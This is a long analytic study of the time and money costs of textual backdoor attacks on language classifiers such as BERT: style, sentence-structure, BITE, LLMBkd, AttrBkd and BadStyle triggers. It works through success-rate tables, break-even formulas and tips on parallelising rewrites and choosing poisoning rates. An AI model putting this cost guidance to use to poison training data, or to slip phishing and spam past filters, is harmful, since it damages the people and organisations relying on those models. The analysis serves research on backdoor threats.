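| Average | | 28.56 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 6.92 |

IMDB reviews are about 12 times as long as SST-2 sentences. Imposing a sentence structure took 28 times as much time on IMDB as on SST-2. ChatGPT took six times as much, the two local models three to four times, and Google Translate about one and a half times.

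### Why the times differ so much

Before SCPN can rewrite a text, a parser has to represent the text's grammatical structure as a tree. Li and colleagues say that this two-step method becomes steadily slower as texts get longer. The parser probably causes most of the slowdown, because the published rewrites of long reviews are short, often a single sentence, so SCPN had little to write. Many parsers also take time proportional to the cube of the sentence length, so the rambling sentences in customer reviews are especially slow to parse. The method was so slow on long texts that the researchers used only part of the large Amazon and Yelp datasets.

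The times for ChatGPT and Google Translate are the full wait for a remote service, including sending the text over the network and resending it when requests were refused because of usage limits. mBART also translates each text into another language and back, but it took only 0.14 seconds for an SST-2 sentence, while Google Translate took 1.69. Most of Google Translate's time was therefore probably overhead, which would also explain why the length of the text made so little difference.

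ChatGPT's measured times for SST-2, AG News, Amazon and IMDB almost exactly fit a formula of 1.2 seconds plus 0.05 seconds per word. For Yelp, the formula gives about 8 seconds, three seconds less than the measured time. More retries on that dataset could account for the difference.

An attacker can shorten the wait by sending several requests at once. Ten parallel requests would cut the average time per text to about a tenth, if the service allowed them. A local model can save a similar amount of time by processing texts in batches. These timings therefore estimate the delay for a single text better than the time needed for a thousand.

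mBART and BART took exactly as long on Yelp as on IMDB, although the IMDB reviews are 70% longer. The likely reason is a cap on the length of text that each model reads or writes. The published samples point the same way: mBART reduced a long review of a comic book to one sentence about its artwork.

### BITE on longer texts

Gupta and colleagues tested BITE on four datasets with average lengths of 10 to 20 words and note that its behaviour on longer texts has yet to be explored. The number of language model predictions should grow roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more positions to fill and also allows more changes, each of which leads to another run over all the positions.

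A 231-word review would allow 80 changes and need about 37,500 to 44,000 predictions, nearly 140 times as many as a 19-word sentence. At the same speed per prediction, that would take about three minutes, compared with 77 seconds for SCPN and 13 for ChatGPT. It could take longer, because the model has to process more text for each prediction. This estimate is for the algorithm as published, and a program that updated only the suggestions near each change could avoid much of the work.

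### Fast rewrites that lose the message

A quick rewrite is of little use if it doesn't trigger the backdoor or if it loses the attacker's message. The next table gives the attack success rates that Li and colleagues measured against BERT with the same five methods.

| Dataset | Sentence structure (SCPN) | Google Translate | mBART | BART | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
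| AG News | 99.4% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Amazon | 43.7% | 98.1% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Yelp | 42.6% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| IMDB | 58.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

SCPN was the slowest and least successful method on long reviews. Li and colleagues explain that this kind of paraphrasing isn't suited to texts of several sentences. Its template describes the structure of a single sentence, so a whole review has to fit that structure.

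BART achieves success rates close to ChatGPT's in about a hundredth of the time, but its rewrites often have nothing to do with the original. In the published samples, BART turned a complaint about a bad horror film into a report of a looming financial crisis, and a news item about the security of the power grid into a remark about the US economy. A spam email rewritten this way might get past a filter, but it would no longer advertise anything. The attack success rate doesn't reflect this problem because it only measures which labels the classifier assigns.

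Translating through Chinese or German takes two requests either way, but the results can be quite different. In a separate comparison on SST-2, Google Translate had a success rate of 84.5% through Chinese and 69.0% through German. The German route left more of the original wording intact, which probably gave the classifier less to learn from.

Two studies had people check whether altered SST-2 sentences kept their original sentiment. Gupta and colleagues tested 60 sentences per attack and found that the sentiment survived in 62% of sentence-structure rewrites, 78% of BITE's sentences, and 80% of a style-transfer model's. In a study by You and colleagues, five graduate students judged 100 sentences per attack. They found the original sentiment in 80% of sentence-structure rewrites, 78% of Biblical-style rewrites by a style-transfer model, and 98% of Biblical-style rewrites by GPT-3.5. The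 students agreed with the original label for 97% of the unaltered sentences, so GPT-3.5 did about as well as possible.

The two studies disagree about sentence structure, which isn't surprising with such small samples. Still, both suggest that a fifth or more of the rewrites from the older models come out wrong. An attacker who needs a particular message to get through has to notice a bad rewrite and try again, and the published times don't include that effort. Li and colleagues, for example, filtered out repetitive and garbled rewrites when preparing the training data, but not at test time.

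### What a rewrite costs in money

An attacker who uses a commercial language model also pays for each rewrite. You et al. published their approximate bills for LLMBkd, and dividing each bill by the number of rewrites gives the price per rewrite.

| Dataset | Styles | Rewrites per style | Bill for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Price per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 14 | 10,413 | $56 | 0.038 cents |
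| HSOL | 4 | 11,593 | $18 | 0.039 cents |
| ToxiGen | 4 | 9,760 | $15 | 0.038 cents |
| AG News | 4 | 13,400 | $21 | 0.039 cents |

Rewriting all 912 negative test sentences of SST-2 costs about 35 cents, at about $0.0004 each, compared with 3 cents for the 69 poisoned samples. The 912 rewrites would take 33 minutes at the speed Li and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, if the attacker sent them one at a time.

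The price per text is almost the same for AG News as for SST-2, although the news texts are about twice as long and providers charge by the amount of text. The bills are approximate and include early experiments, so this price is a rough average for short texts.

Rewriting a longer text would cost more, because the attacker pays for the instruction to the model, the original text and the rewrite. LLMBkd's instruction is about 15 words long. If the rewrite is as long as the original, the total is about 53 words for an SST-2 sentence and 477 for an IMDB review. If every word has the same price, rewriting the review would cost nine times as much as rewriting the sentence, or about a third of a cent. A batch of 912 reviews would cost about $3.

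You et al. found that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, produced less effective attacks on average than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it cost ten times as much per rewrite.

All these prices and speeds date from 2023. Models of similar quality have become much cheaper since then, so 35 cents is best read as an upper limit for 912 short rewrites at GPT-3.5's level. A further tenfold price cut would save only about 30 cents on an attack of this size, but it would reduce the bill for a million short rewrites from about $380 to $38.

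Checking the rewrites by hand would cost far more than producing them. You et al. gave each student a $25 gift card for labelling 600 sentences, which they expected to take about an hour. That is six seconds and about 4 cents per sentence, roughly 100 times the price of rewriting one. At that rate, reading all 912 rewritten sentences would take an hour and a half and cost $38. An attacker can read them without paying anyone, but a faster or cheaper model doesn't reduce the time this takes.

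### Subtler triggers at a similar price

Later attacks still use one prompt and one rewrite per text, but their triggers are harder to notice. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) presents AttrBkd, whose trigger is a single feature of a style, such as old-fashioned word choice, instead of the whole style. Its prompt is a little longer than LLMBkd's because it has to describe the feature, but the work per input is otherwise the same.

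The additional work comes earlier, when the attacker chooses the feature. In the main version of AttrBkd, a language model lists five stylistic features for each text in a sample from an older attack. The researchers used 1% of that attack's poisoned texts. A program then groups similar descriptions, and the attacker picks one of the most common. The attacker only has to do this once.

To test how noticeable the triggers were, You and Lowd mixed altered SST-2 texts with clean ones and asked seven students to pick out the suspicious ones. The table shows how often the students missed an altered text and the attack success rates at a 5% poisoning rate. Each AttrBkd feature comes from the older attack in the same row.

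| Older attack | Missed by readers | Success rate | Missed with AttrBkd | Success rate with AttrBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 22% | 95.7% | 72% | 72.0% |
| Sentence structure | 38% | 80.6% | 64% | 99.8% |
| LLMBkd, Biblical style | 36% | 99.6% | 45% | 99.7% |
| LLMBkd, style of tweets | 54% | 95.9% | 64% | 97.3% |

The students missed more than three times as many of the altered texts when the attacker paid for a rewrite instead of using the fixed sentence, but the attack succeeded less often. AttrBkd was somewhat harder to spot than LLMBkd, at practically the same cost per input and with no loss of success. The test used only 20 altered texts per attack, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

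The choice of language model can shift work between training and test time. You and Lowd tried four models: Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Llama 3 expressed the chosen features most strongly, and its rewrites often gave success rates above 90% with only 1% of the training set poisoned. The other models' rewrites were subtler and may need more poisoned samples to be as effective. Llama 3 and Mixtral can be downloaded, so an attacker with suitable hardware can run them without paying for each rewrite or waiting for a remote service.

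Price can still matter in research. In one comparison, You and Lowd left out GPT-4 because of their budget. But they were testing many triggers on three datasets, whereas an attacker with one trigger and a few hundred inputs would need far fewer rewrites.

### Rewriting only part of a text

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rewriting to generative models, such as assistants that summarise emails or draft replies. In its attack, BadStyle, the attacker publishes a backdoored model and waits for a company to use it. The attacker then sends the company an email or support ticket with sentences in the trigger style, and the model adds content the attacker chose to its response.

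BadStyle's rewriting instructions are much longer than LLMBkd's. They include a worked example and tell the model to preserve all the information in the text. For a 19-word sentence, the attacker would pay for roughly three times as many words as with LLMBkd, or about a tenth of a cent at the 2023 price. The longer prompt is meant to produce rewrites that keep the original meaning, so the attacker may have to redo fewer of them.

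BadStyle could also save money on long inputs, because the attacker rewrites only the sentences that carry the style and leaves the rest of the text ordinary. A ten-paragraph email could therefore cost no more than a short one. This may not work as well against a text classifier trained on fully rewritten reviews. If only a few sentences in a long negative review were styled, the trigger would be weaker and the rest of the text would still be evidence for the correct label.

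## Measured times for both stages in one experiment

The timings so far come from different machines and experiments, so it is hard to compare the time an attack takes once with the time it takes for each input. In the BITE paper, Yan, Gupta and Ren timed both stages of three attacks on the same data and graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

The experiment used SST-2 with a poisoning rate of 1% and "positive" as the target label. Each attack altered 69 positive training sentences and kept their labels. After BERT trained on the data, the same attack altered the 912 negative test sentences. The style attack rewrites sentences in Biblical English, and the sentence-structure attack rewrites them to open with a subordinate clause.

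| | Style | Sentence structure | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 69 training sentences | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time for 912 test sentences | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Seconds per training sentence | 0.87 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Seconds per test sentence | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.38 |

The first two rows are the published times, and the last two are calculated from them. Yan and colleagues give BITE's test time as about 1.3 seconds per sentence, slightly less than the 1.38 calculated from the published times. The difference is probably due to rounding.

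### Why BITE's two figures differ

The style attack rewrites one sentence at a time at both stages, so it takes almost the same time per sentence in each.

BITE's figures differ by a factor of about eight because only the training stage includes the search for trigger words.

If BITE takes as long to alter a training sentence as a test sentence, altering 69 training sentences takes about 95 seconds. That leaves more than 10 of the 12 minutes for the search and any time the program needs to start up. The 10.4 seconds per poisoned sentence is therefore mostly a share of the search time, and poisoning one more sentence won't necessarily add another 10.4 seconds.

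The sentence-structure attack took twice as long per sentence in training as at test time. This difference is harder to explain because the attack, like the style attack, does the same job at both stages.

### Estimating a start-up cost

One possible reason is a fixed cost, such as the time to load the models, which 69 sentences share at one stage and 912 at the other. If both stages have the same fixed cost F and the same cost c for each of n sentences, then

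time = F + c × n

We can solve for F and c from the two measured times. For the style attack, the extra 843 test sentences took 11 more minutes, so c is 0.78 seconds per sentence and F is about 6 seconds. For the sentence-structure attack, c is 1.14 seconds per sentence and F is about 101 seconds.

A straight line fits any two points, so the good fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Because the times are rounded to the nearest minute, the style attack's fixed time could be anything from zero to about 40 seconds. For the sentence-structure attack, the range is 67 to 136 seconds, so rounding alone can't explain the gap between its two figures. A fixed start-up time is plausible for that attack because the program has to load a parser as well as a paraphrasing model. The 69 training sentences could instead have been unusually slow to parse, but to explain the gap they would have had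 to take at least 1.7 times as long as the test sentences on average.

The same formula gives a wrong answer for BITE. It yields a fixed time of 11.3 minutes plus 0.64 seconds per sentence, which would mean an attacker with a finished trigger list needs over 11 minutes to alter a single test sentence. The formula assumes that both stages have the same fixed time, but BITE's search happens only at the training stage. Spreading the search over both stages also underestimates the time per test sentence by more than half.

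### How precise the times are

Rounding affects the shortest time most. The style attack's training time, published as one minute, could be anything from 30 to 90 seconds, an uncertainty of 50% in either direction. The table gives the range of seconds per sentence that fits each published time.

| | Style | Sentence structure | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.43–1.30 | 2.2–3.0 | 10.0–10.9 |
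| Test | 0.76–0.82 | 1.22–1.28 | 1.35–1.41 |

The three attacks rank in the same order at both stages, whatever the exact times were. However, Yan and colleagues give a spread for the success rates but report no repeat runs for the timings. They also don't state whether the times include loading the models or how many sentences each model processed at once.

Such details can matter more than rounding. Li and colleagues measured 2.77 seconds per SST-2 sentence for the same kind of sentence-structure rewrite, more than twice the 1.25 seconds measured here. At test time, BITE took only about 10% longer than the sentence-structure attack, so a different program or graphics card could easily reverse their order. At the training stage, BITE took 12 minutes and the style attack took one, so their order is much less likely to change.

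It is also unclear how the researchers timed the paraphrase attacks on 69 sentences, but a separate run on those sentences seems more likely than a share of the time for a longer run. Under the instructions for their released code, the user rewrites the entire training set and then picks out the sentences to poison. At the speeds measured on the test set, rewriting all 6,920 sentences would take about an hour and a half for the style attack and nearly two and a half hours for the sentence-structure attack, so the published times must either cover only the 69 sentences or be a share of a longer run. A share would include almost no start-up time, which would leave the sentence-structure attack's slow training figure unexplained.

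All the times are for one poisoning rate and one dataset, whose sentences average 19 words. Yan and colleagues tested the attacks on three other datasets and at other poisoning rates, but published no timings for those.

### Time per successful input

An altered text that the classifier still labels correctly is useless to an attacker who wants misclassified texts. At the 1% poisoning rate, the three attacks had very different success rates, and ranking them by time per success reverses the order of their measured times.

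| | Style | Sentence structure | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 17.0% | 30.9% | 62.8% |
| Successes among 912 inputs | 155 | 282 | 573 |
| Test time per success | 4.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Test and training time per success | 5.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The last three rows are calculated from the published figures. BITE was the slowest attack at both stages but took the least time per success, even including its 12 minutes of preparation. The last row depends on the number of inputs, because BITE's preparation would add more time per success in a smaller batch.

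Even allowing for rounding and the reported spread in success rates, BITE has the lowest test time per success, at 2.1 to 2.3 seconds, compared with at least 3.7 seconds for each of the other two attacks. The order of those two is uncertain because their ranges overlap. Using a larger victim model, BERT-Large, made little difference, with success rates of 16.3%, 29.2% and 61.3%.

BITE's lead depends on how much of the training set the attacker can see. The timed version uses word counts from the whole set. The version that uses only the attacker's own texts succeeded on 32.3% of inputs. If it takes as long per sentence as the timed version, it needs about 4.3 seconds per success, which is no better than the paraphrase attacks.

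It also depends on the dataset and the poisoning rate. The next table applies the test times from SST-2 to other published success rates. It includes two other datasets, whose texts are about as long as those in SST-2. Forum posts that may contain hate speech average 18.3 words, and tweets sorted by emotion average 19.6. The results are estimates, since nobody timed the attacks in these settings.

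| Setting | Style | Sentence structure | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 1% poisoned | 4.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| SST-2, 5% poisoned | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Tweets, 1% poisoned | 3.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Hate speech, 1% poisoned | 1.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

At a 5% poisoning rate on SST-2, the success rates of the paraphrase attacks rise to 31.5% and 49.9%, while BITE's rises only to 66.2%, so BITE loses most of its advantage. On hate speech, the sentence-structure attack succeeds almost as often as BITE (78.3% against 79.1%), and BITE takes the most time of the three attacks.

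A later experiment on SST-2 by Kirci and Gursoy supports the same conclusion. At a 2% poisoning rate with randomly chosen samples, they measured success rates of 28.0% for the style attack, 36.3% for the sentence-structure attack and 62.4% for BITE. Combined with the test times from Yan and colleagues, these rates give 2.8, 3.4 and 2.2 seconds per success. Choosing the samples with a surrogate model raised the sentence-structure attack's success rate to 55.3%, or 2.3 seconds per success, almost the same as BITE.

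Time per success is also a useful measure only for an attacker with many interchangeable texts, such as a spammer who can send another message when one fails. Someone who needs one particular review to get through cares much more about the success rate, which is 63% for BITE and 17% for the style attack, than about a second or two of computing.

### Successes that need no backdoor

Some of the counted successes would have happened without any poisoning. A clean BERT model in the same experiment classified 91.3% of the ordinary test sentences correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the two labels, it would classify about 79 of the 912 unaltered negative sentences as positive, which is about half of the style attack's 155 successes.

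Altering the sentences causes further mistakes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then gave both the same altered texts. On SST-2, the clean BERT model assigned the target label to 25.5% of the sentences with the trigger structure, compared with 8.9% of those with inserted rare words. They suggest that rewriting has this effect because it can produce text unlike anything in the training data and can change what the text means. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the attack success rate to measure how much the backdoor contributes.

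Yan and colleagues don't report how a clean model labels their altered sentences. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) measured this on SST-2 in *Here's a Free Lunch*, and found that a clean BERT model gave the target label to 16.8% of the sentence-structure rewrites and 41.4% of BITE's sentences. BITE's rate is probably so high because many of its trigger words are associated with the target label even before the attack. Its rate was 3.9% on news topics, where these associations may affect the label less than the subject matter does.

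Subtracting these rates shrinks BITE's advantage considerably. Its success rate at 1% falls from 62.8% to 21.4%, and the sentence-structure attack's falls from 30.9% to 14.1%. BITE then takes about 6.5 seconds of test time per additional success, and the sentence-structure attack takes about 8.9 seconds. With training time included, both take just over 10 seconds per additional success.

These figures are only a rough guide because they combine two different experiments. Arora and colleagues used "negative" as the target label, poisoned 20% of the data and trained on 67,349 texts, nearly ten times as many as Yan and colleagues. With the 25.5% that Shen and colleagues measured, the sentence-structure attack would need much more test time per additional success, about 23 seconds.

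The subtraction doesn't work for the style attack. Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT model gave the target label to 80% of sentences in Biblical style, far above the 17.0% that Yan and colleagues measured on a poisoned model. The set-ups must differ in some important way, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

The short time per success on hate speech should be treated with similar caution. Kirci and Gursoy's results suggest that about 86% of the test posts are harmless, so a classifier can miss many hateful posts and still be accurate overall. With its accuracy of 91.4%, the clean model could be missing up to 60% of the hateful posts, which is higher than the style attack's 55.3% success rate on that dataset.

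Whether to subtract the errors a clean model would also make depends on the purpose of the comparison. The unadjusted figures describe the time spent by an attacker who only wants a wrong label, whatever its cause. But if a clean model would have made the same mistake, the time spent poisoning the training data was wasted for that input.

### When the altered text changes its meaning

A success can also be worthless if the rewrite changes the meaning the attacker wanted to keep. If a rewrite turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that labels it positive is correct. In Yan and colleagues' human evaluation, 80% of sentences kept their original label under the style attack, 62% under the sentence-structure attack and 78% under BITE.

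If changed meanings were equally common among successes and failures, dividing by these shares would give the test time per useful success, which would be 5.8 seconds for the style attack, 6.5 for the sentence-structure attack and 2.8 for BITE. The real figures are probably higher, because a sentence whose meaning has become positive is especially likely to be labelled "positive" and so count as a success.

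In the worst case, changed meanings account for all the successes of the style attack, which changed the meaning of 20% of sentences and succeeded on 17.0%, and of the sentence-structure attack, which changed 38% and succeeded on 30.9%. BITE changed 22% and succeeded on 62.8%, so the classifier got at least 40.8% of inputs wrong even though their meaning hadn't changed. Even in the worst case, each BITE success that kept the sentence's meaning would take only 3.4 seconds of test time.

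The check covered only 60 sentences per attack, so each share could easily be off by ten percentage points. An error that large could make the worst case for the paraphrase attacks less severe, but BITE would still have a useful success rate of about 30% if its share were ten points lower.

In a later study, You and Lowd found a far worse result for rewrites that change sentence structure. The original label fitted only about 18% of these rewrites, against 93% of unaltered sentences. They rated no more than 20 sentences per attack, and their version of the attack deliberately picks poisoned samples that a clean model is likely to get wrong. This tends to select rewrites that have lost their original sentiment, so 18% is probably too low for an ordinary test input. The result still supports the view that many of this attack's apparent successes come from bad rewrites.

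### How Yan and colleagues interpret the costs

Yan and colleagues conclude that BITE has no computational advantage, but that the computation it requires isn't a major concern for an attacker. They reason that the attacker prepares the training samples once and offline, the poisoning rate is usually low in practice, and the test-time work grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. They call 1.3 seconds per input acceptable.

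The first part is right about time per text but understates the results. The whole attack took 33 minutes with BITE and 13 with the style attack. The extra 20 minutes gave the attacker about 418 more successes, or one every 2.9 seconds. On SST-2 at a 1% poisoning rate, BITE therefore has a cost advantage if the attacker counts successes, although part of it may come from mistakes that a clean model would also make.

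Some of their reasons for calling the running time acceptable are stronger than others. Preparing the samples offline makes a 12-minute wait harmless, since nothing in the attack depends on finishing quickly. A low poisoning rate probably helps less than they suggest, because most of those 12 minutes seem to be spent on the search. Their claim that test time grows in proportion to the number of inputs follows from how the algorithm works, but they timed only one batch, so they didn't test it.

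One graphics card takes 1.38 seconds to alter a short sentence, so it can alter about 2,600 in an hour, which is enough for many purposes. But the paper's example of a serious attack is a phishing email that gets past a filter, and emails are usually much longer than 19 words. The table doesn't show whether the time would still be acceptable for emails.

The comparison also leaves out the fastest option, a fixed inserted word. In Kirci and Gursoy's experiment, such a trigger succeeded on 93.1% of SST-2 inputs even with randomly chosen samples. BITE's 33 minutes therefore go toward making the trigger less conspicuous.

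## How total cost grows with the poisoning rate and the number of test inputs

Gupta and colleagues timed BITE and its two rivals at one poisoning rate and on one batch of test sentences. To estimate what other attacks would cost, we can split the attacker's work into terms that grow separately:

total cost = S + r × D × a + N × c

- S is the cost of setup, trigger search and sample selection.
- r is the poisoning rate and D is the number of texts in the training set, so r × D is the number of poisoned samples.
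- a is the cost of altering one training text.
- N is the number of test inputs and c is the per-input cost.

The costs can be measured in seconds or in money. Doubling the poisoning rate doubles the middle term, and doubling the number of test inputs doubles the last term. S stays the same for most attacks, but it grows for BITE because its search takes longer when there are more sentences to poison.

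### The break-even number

These terms also give the break-even number:

break-even number = (S + r × D × a) / c

At this point, the average cost per input, including preparation, is twice c. With ten times as many inputs, preparation adds only 10% to c.

If the attacker rewrites training and test texts in the same way and setup adds almost nothing to the total, then a equals c and the break-even number reduces to r × D, the number of poisoned samples. A faster model doesn't change this number because it shortens both stages equally.

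The next table gives the break-even numbers for the three attacks on SST-2 at a 1% poisoning rate, calculated from the published times. The last column allows for rounding to the nearest minute.

| Attack | Training stage | Per input | Break-even number | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1 minute | 0.79 seconds | 76 | 36–119 |
| Sentence structure | 3 minutes | 1.25 seconds | 144 | 117–173 |
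| BITE | 12 minutes | 1.38 seconds | 521 | 488–556 |

The style attack is close to the simple case, with 76 inputs for 69 poisoned samples. BITE uses over seven times as many inputs as poisoned samples because it searches for trigger words.

Sample selection can raise the break-even number much further. For LLMBkd, the GPT-3.5 attack by You and colleagues, that number is 69 at a 1% poisoning rate without selection. With selection, the attacker rewrites all 6,920 training sentences, so the number is 6,920 at any poisoning rate, even before counting the surrogate model.

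For a fixed inserted word, c is so small that the break-even number has little practical meaning. If a program needs a thousandth of a second per text, nine minutes of surrogate training equals the cost of 540,000 inputs. It's more useful to ask when an attack with expensive preparation and cheap inputs overtakes one with the opposite pattern. That happens at

N = (difference in training-stage cost) / (difference in per-input cost)

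A fixed word with a surrogate takes about nine minutes to prepare and almost nothing per input, while the style attack takes one minute and then 0.79 seconds per input. The fixed word therefore becomes the cheaper option after about 600 inputs. (This is a rough figure, since the two preparation times come from different graphics cards.)

### BITE with 1, 912 and 10,000 inputs

| Test inputs | Training stage | Test stage | Total | Average per input |
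|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 912 | 12 minutes | 21 minutes | 33 minutes | 2.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 12 minutes | 3.8 hours | 4.0 hours | 1.5 seconds |

Gupta and colleagues measured both stages for 912 inputs. The other rows are extrapolations that assume the same average sentence length and the same graphics card.

An attacker with one review to disguise spends nearly all the time on preparation, but with 10,000 inputs, preparation takes only 5% of the total. The gap between BITE and the style attack also narrows in relative terms as the batch grows. BITE takes about 12 times as long for one input, 2.5 times as long for 912 and 1.8 times as long for 10,000.

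An attacker can divide the test inputs among several graphics cards, because the program alters each input independently. Ten cards would cut the 3.8 hours to about 23 minutes. The search for trigger words is harder to divide, because its rounds have to run in order.

### Is test time independent of the poisoning rate?

Gupta and colleagues state that BITE's test time is linear in the number of inputs, "regardless of the training-time poisoning rate". They timed only one batch, which isn't enough to confirm this, but both parts of the claim follow from how the algorithm works.

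Total test time grows linearly with the number of inputs only when the inputs are similar in length, since 1,000 long reviews would take far more than ten times as long as 100 short sentences.

A different poisoning rate can change the length and order of the trigger list. But looking up a few thousand more words takes only milliseconds, and the limit on changes per sentence still caps how many times the language model runs.

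The claim applies only to the time per input, though. A higher poisoning rate usually makes the backdoor more reliable, so the attacker needs fewer inputs for the same number of successes.

### Why BITE's preparation takes longer at higher rates

At a 5% poisoning rate, BITE's language model fills the positions in 346 sentences instead of 69. If the whole training stage grew in proportion, it would take about an hour instead of 12 minutes.

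That figure is a guess, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of poisoned samples. If the search took the same time as before and each additional sentence needed only the 1.38 seconds measured at the test stage, preparation would take about 18 minutes. It could take more than an hour if the additional sentences increased both the number of rounds and the length of each one.

At a 5% poisoning rate, the break-even number would be about 800 inputs with the 18-minute estimate and 2,600 with the one-hour estimate. The style attack is much easier to predict. Rewriting 346 sentences would take about five minutes, and the attack would break even at roughly 346 inputs.

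### When preparation takes days

On SST-2, even BITE's preparation is short because there are so few poisoned samples. Preparation takes much longer with a high poisoning rate and long texts, as in the BGMAttack experiments by Li and colleagues. They poisoned about 15% of each training set, which for IMDB means 3,750 of 25,000 reviews. The table shows that number multiplied by the average time they measured for rewriting one review, along with the times for a 1% rate for comparison.

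| Rewriting method | 250 reviews (1%) | 3,750 reviews (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure (SCPN) | 5.3 hours | 80 hours |
| ChatGPT | 54 minutes | 13 hours |
| Google Translate | 10 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| mBART | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| BART | 38 seconds | 9 minutes |

At the 15% poisoning rate, the break-even number is 3,750 test inputs for every method, although the slowest method takes more than 500 times as long as the fastest. An attacker with fewer inputs than that spends more time on the training data than on the test inputs. With a method that takes 77 seconds per text, an attacker who has only one review to get past the classifier would spend 80 hours on the training data.

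Training sets larger than IMDB take longer to poison at the same rate. Even the cut-down Yelp dataset has 50,000 training reviews, so poisoning 15% of it means rewriting the sentence structure of 7,500 reviews, which takes about 102 hours. With ten times as many training reviews, it would take about six weeks.

Such a high rate may be unnecessary. Kirci and Gursoy poisoned 2% of IMDB, or 450 reviews, in a clean-label attack with the same kind of trigger. When they chose the reviews with a surrogate model, the success rate against BERT was 95.3%. Li and colleagues poisoned 3,750 reviews and changed labels, but reached only 58.2%. The implementations may differ in other ways, but at 77 seconds per review, rewriting 450 reviews instead of 3,750 would save about 70 hours.

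### What a higher rate buys

A higher poisoning rate usually makes the attack more successful, but the gains vary a lot between attacks. Gupta and colleagues measured success rates on SST-2 with 69 and 346 poisoned sentences. The last column shows the difference as additional successes among the 912 test inputs.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 17.0% | 31.5% | 132 |
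| Sentence structure | 30.9% | 49.9% | 173 |
| BITE | 62.8% | 66.2% | 31 |

BITE gains least because it is already fairly successful at the lower rate. Gupta and colleagues attribute that success to links between words and labels that exist in the data before poisoning. The other two attacks use features that are rare in ordinary reviews, so the classifier has to learn the link between those features and the label almost entirely from poisoned samples.

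Kirci and Gursoy tested a style attack with selected samples at seven rates between 0.5% and 10%. On the hate-speech forum posts, the success rate rose from zero to about 60%. On IMDB it was already close to 100% at a rate of 1% or 2%, so more poisoning could barely raise it. The curves for SST-2 and the forum posts began to flatten after 5%.

Li and colleagues report that BGMAttack with ChatGPT had a success rate of 91.0% on AG News when they poisoned 3% of the data, compared with 98.2% in their main experiment. If the main experiment poisoned 15% of the 110,000 training texts, rewriting them with ChatGPT would have taken about 14 hours, compared with less than three hours at the 3% rate. Raising the success rate by about seven percentage points would therefore have taken over 11 more hours.

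Poisoning more data can also make the attack easier to notice. Li and colleagues found that clean accuracy on AG News fell as the poisoning rate rose. In their main experiment on SST-2, poisoning with ChatGPT's rewrites lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 86.4%, a drop that could make a victim suspicious. Inserting a rare word at the same rate lowered it by less than one percentage point, so the drop also depends on the trigger.

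A more effective trigger can make a higher poisoning rate unnecessary. You et al. found that LLMBkd at a 1% rate matched or beat the older attacks at 5% on all four of their datasets. Its Biblical style already reached 92.0% on SST-2 at the lower rate, so raising the rate could improve it only slightly. Going to 5% would add only about 10 cents to the cost of rewriting.

### The cheapest rate for a given number of successes

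An attacker who wants K successes needs about K divided by the success rate in test inputs. With that number in place of N, the equation becomes

total cost = S + r × D × a + (K / success rate) × c

A higher poisoning rate increases the second term but usually reduces the third, so whether it saves time overall depends on K. The next table estimates the values of K for which raising the rate from 1% to 5% saves time on SST-2.

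| Attack | Extra preparation | Test time saved per success | Successes needed to recover the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | About 4 minutes | 2.1 seconds | About 100 |
| Sentence structure | 6–12 minutes | 1.5 seconds | 225–470 |
| BITE | 6–48 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 3,400–25,000 |

For the sentence-structure attack, the lower figure uses the measured time per test sentence, and the higher figure uses the slower time per training sentence. For BITE, the range comes from the 18-minute and one-hour estimates. The BITE figures are especially rough because a gain of 3.4 percentage points is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

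The calculation suggests that a style attacker with a few hundred texts should poison more of the training data, if they can. A BITE attacker would need thousands of successes before the extra preparation saved any time. These figures count every wrong label as a success, even when a clean model would also have been wrong.

### Does the rate or the count matter?

In the cost equation so far, the attacker chooses a poisoning rate, which is multiplied by the size of the training set to give the number of poisoned samples. But the number needed for the attack to succeed may not grow with the training set. If success depends on the rate, a training set ten times larger needs ten times as many poisoned samples, but if it depends on the number of poisoned samples, the size of the training set doesn't affect the middle term of the equation.

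You et al. poisoned 1% of each of four datasets of very different sizes, always using selected samples. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Style-transfer model | LLMBkd, Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 58 | 6.8% | 99.3% | 93.6% | 40.0% | 99.9% |
| SST-2 | 69 | 9.0% | 86.1% | 51.8% | 45.0% | 96.7% |
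| ToxiGen | 72 | 27.6% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 79.1% | 99.0% |
| AG News | 1,080 | 77.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 80.4% | 99.9% |

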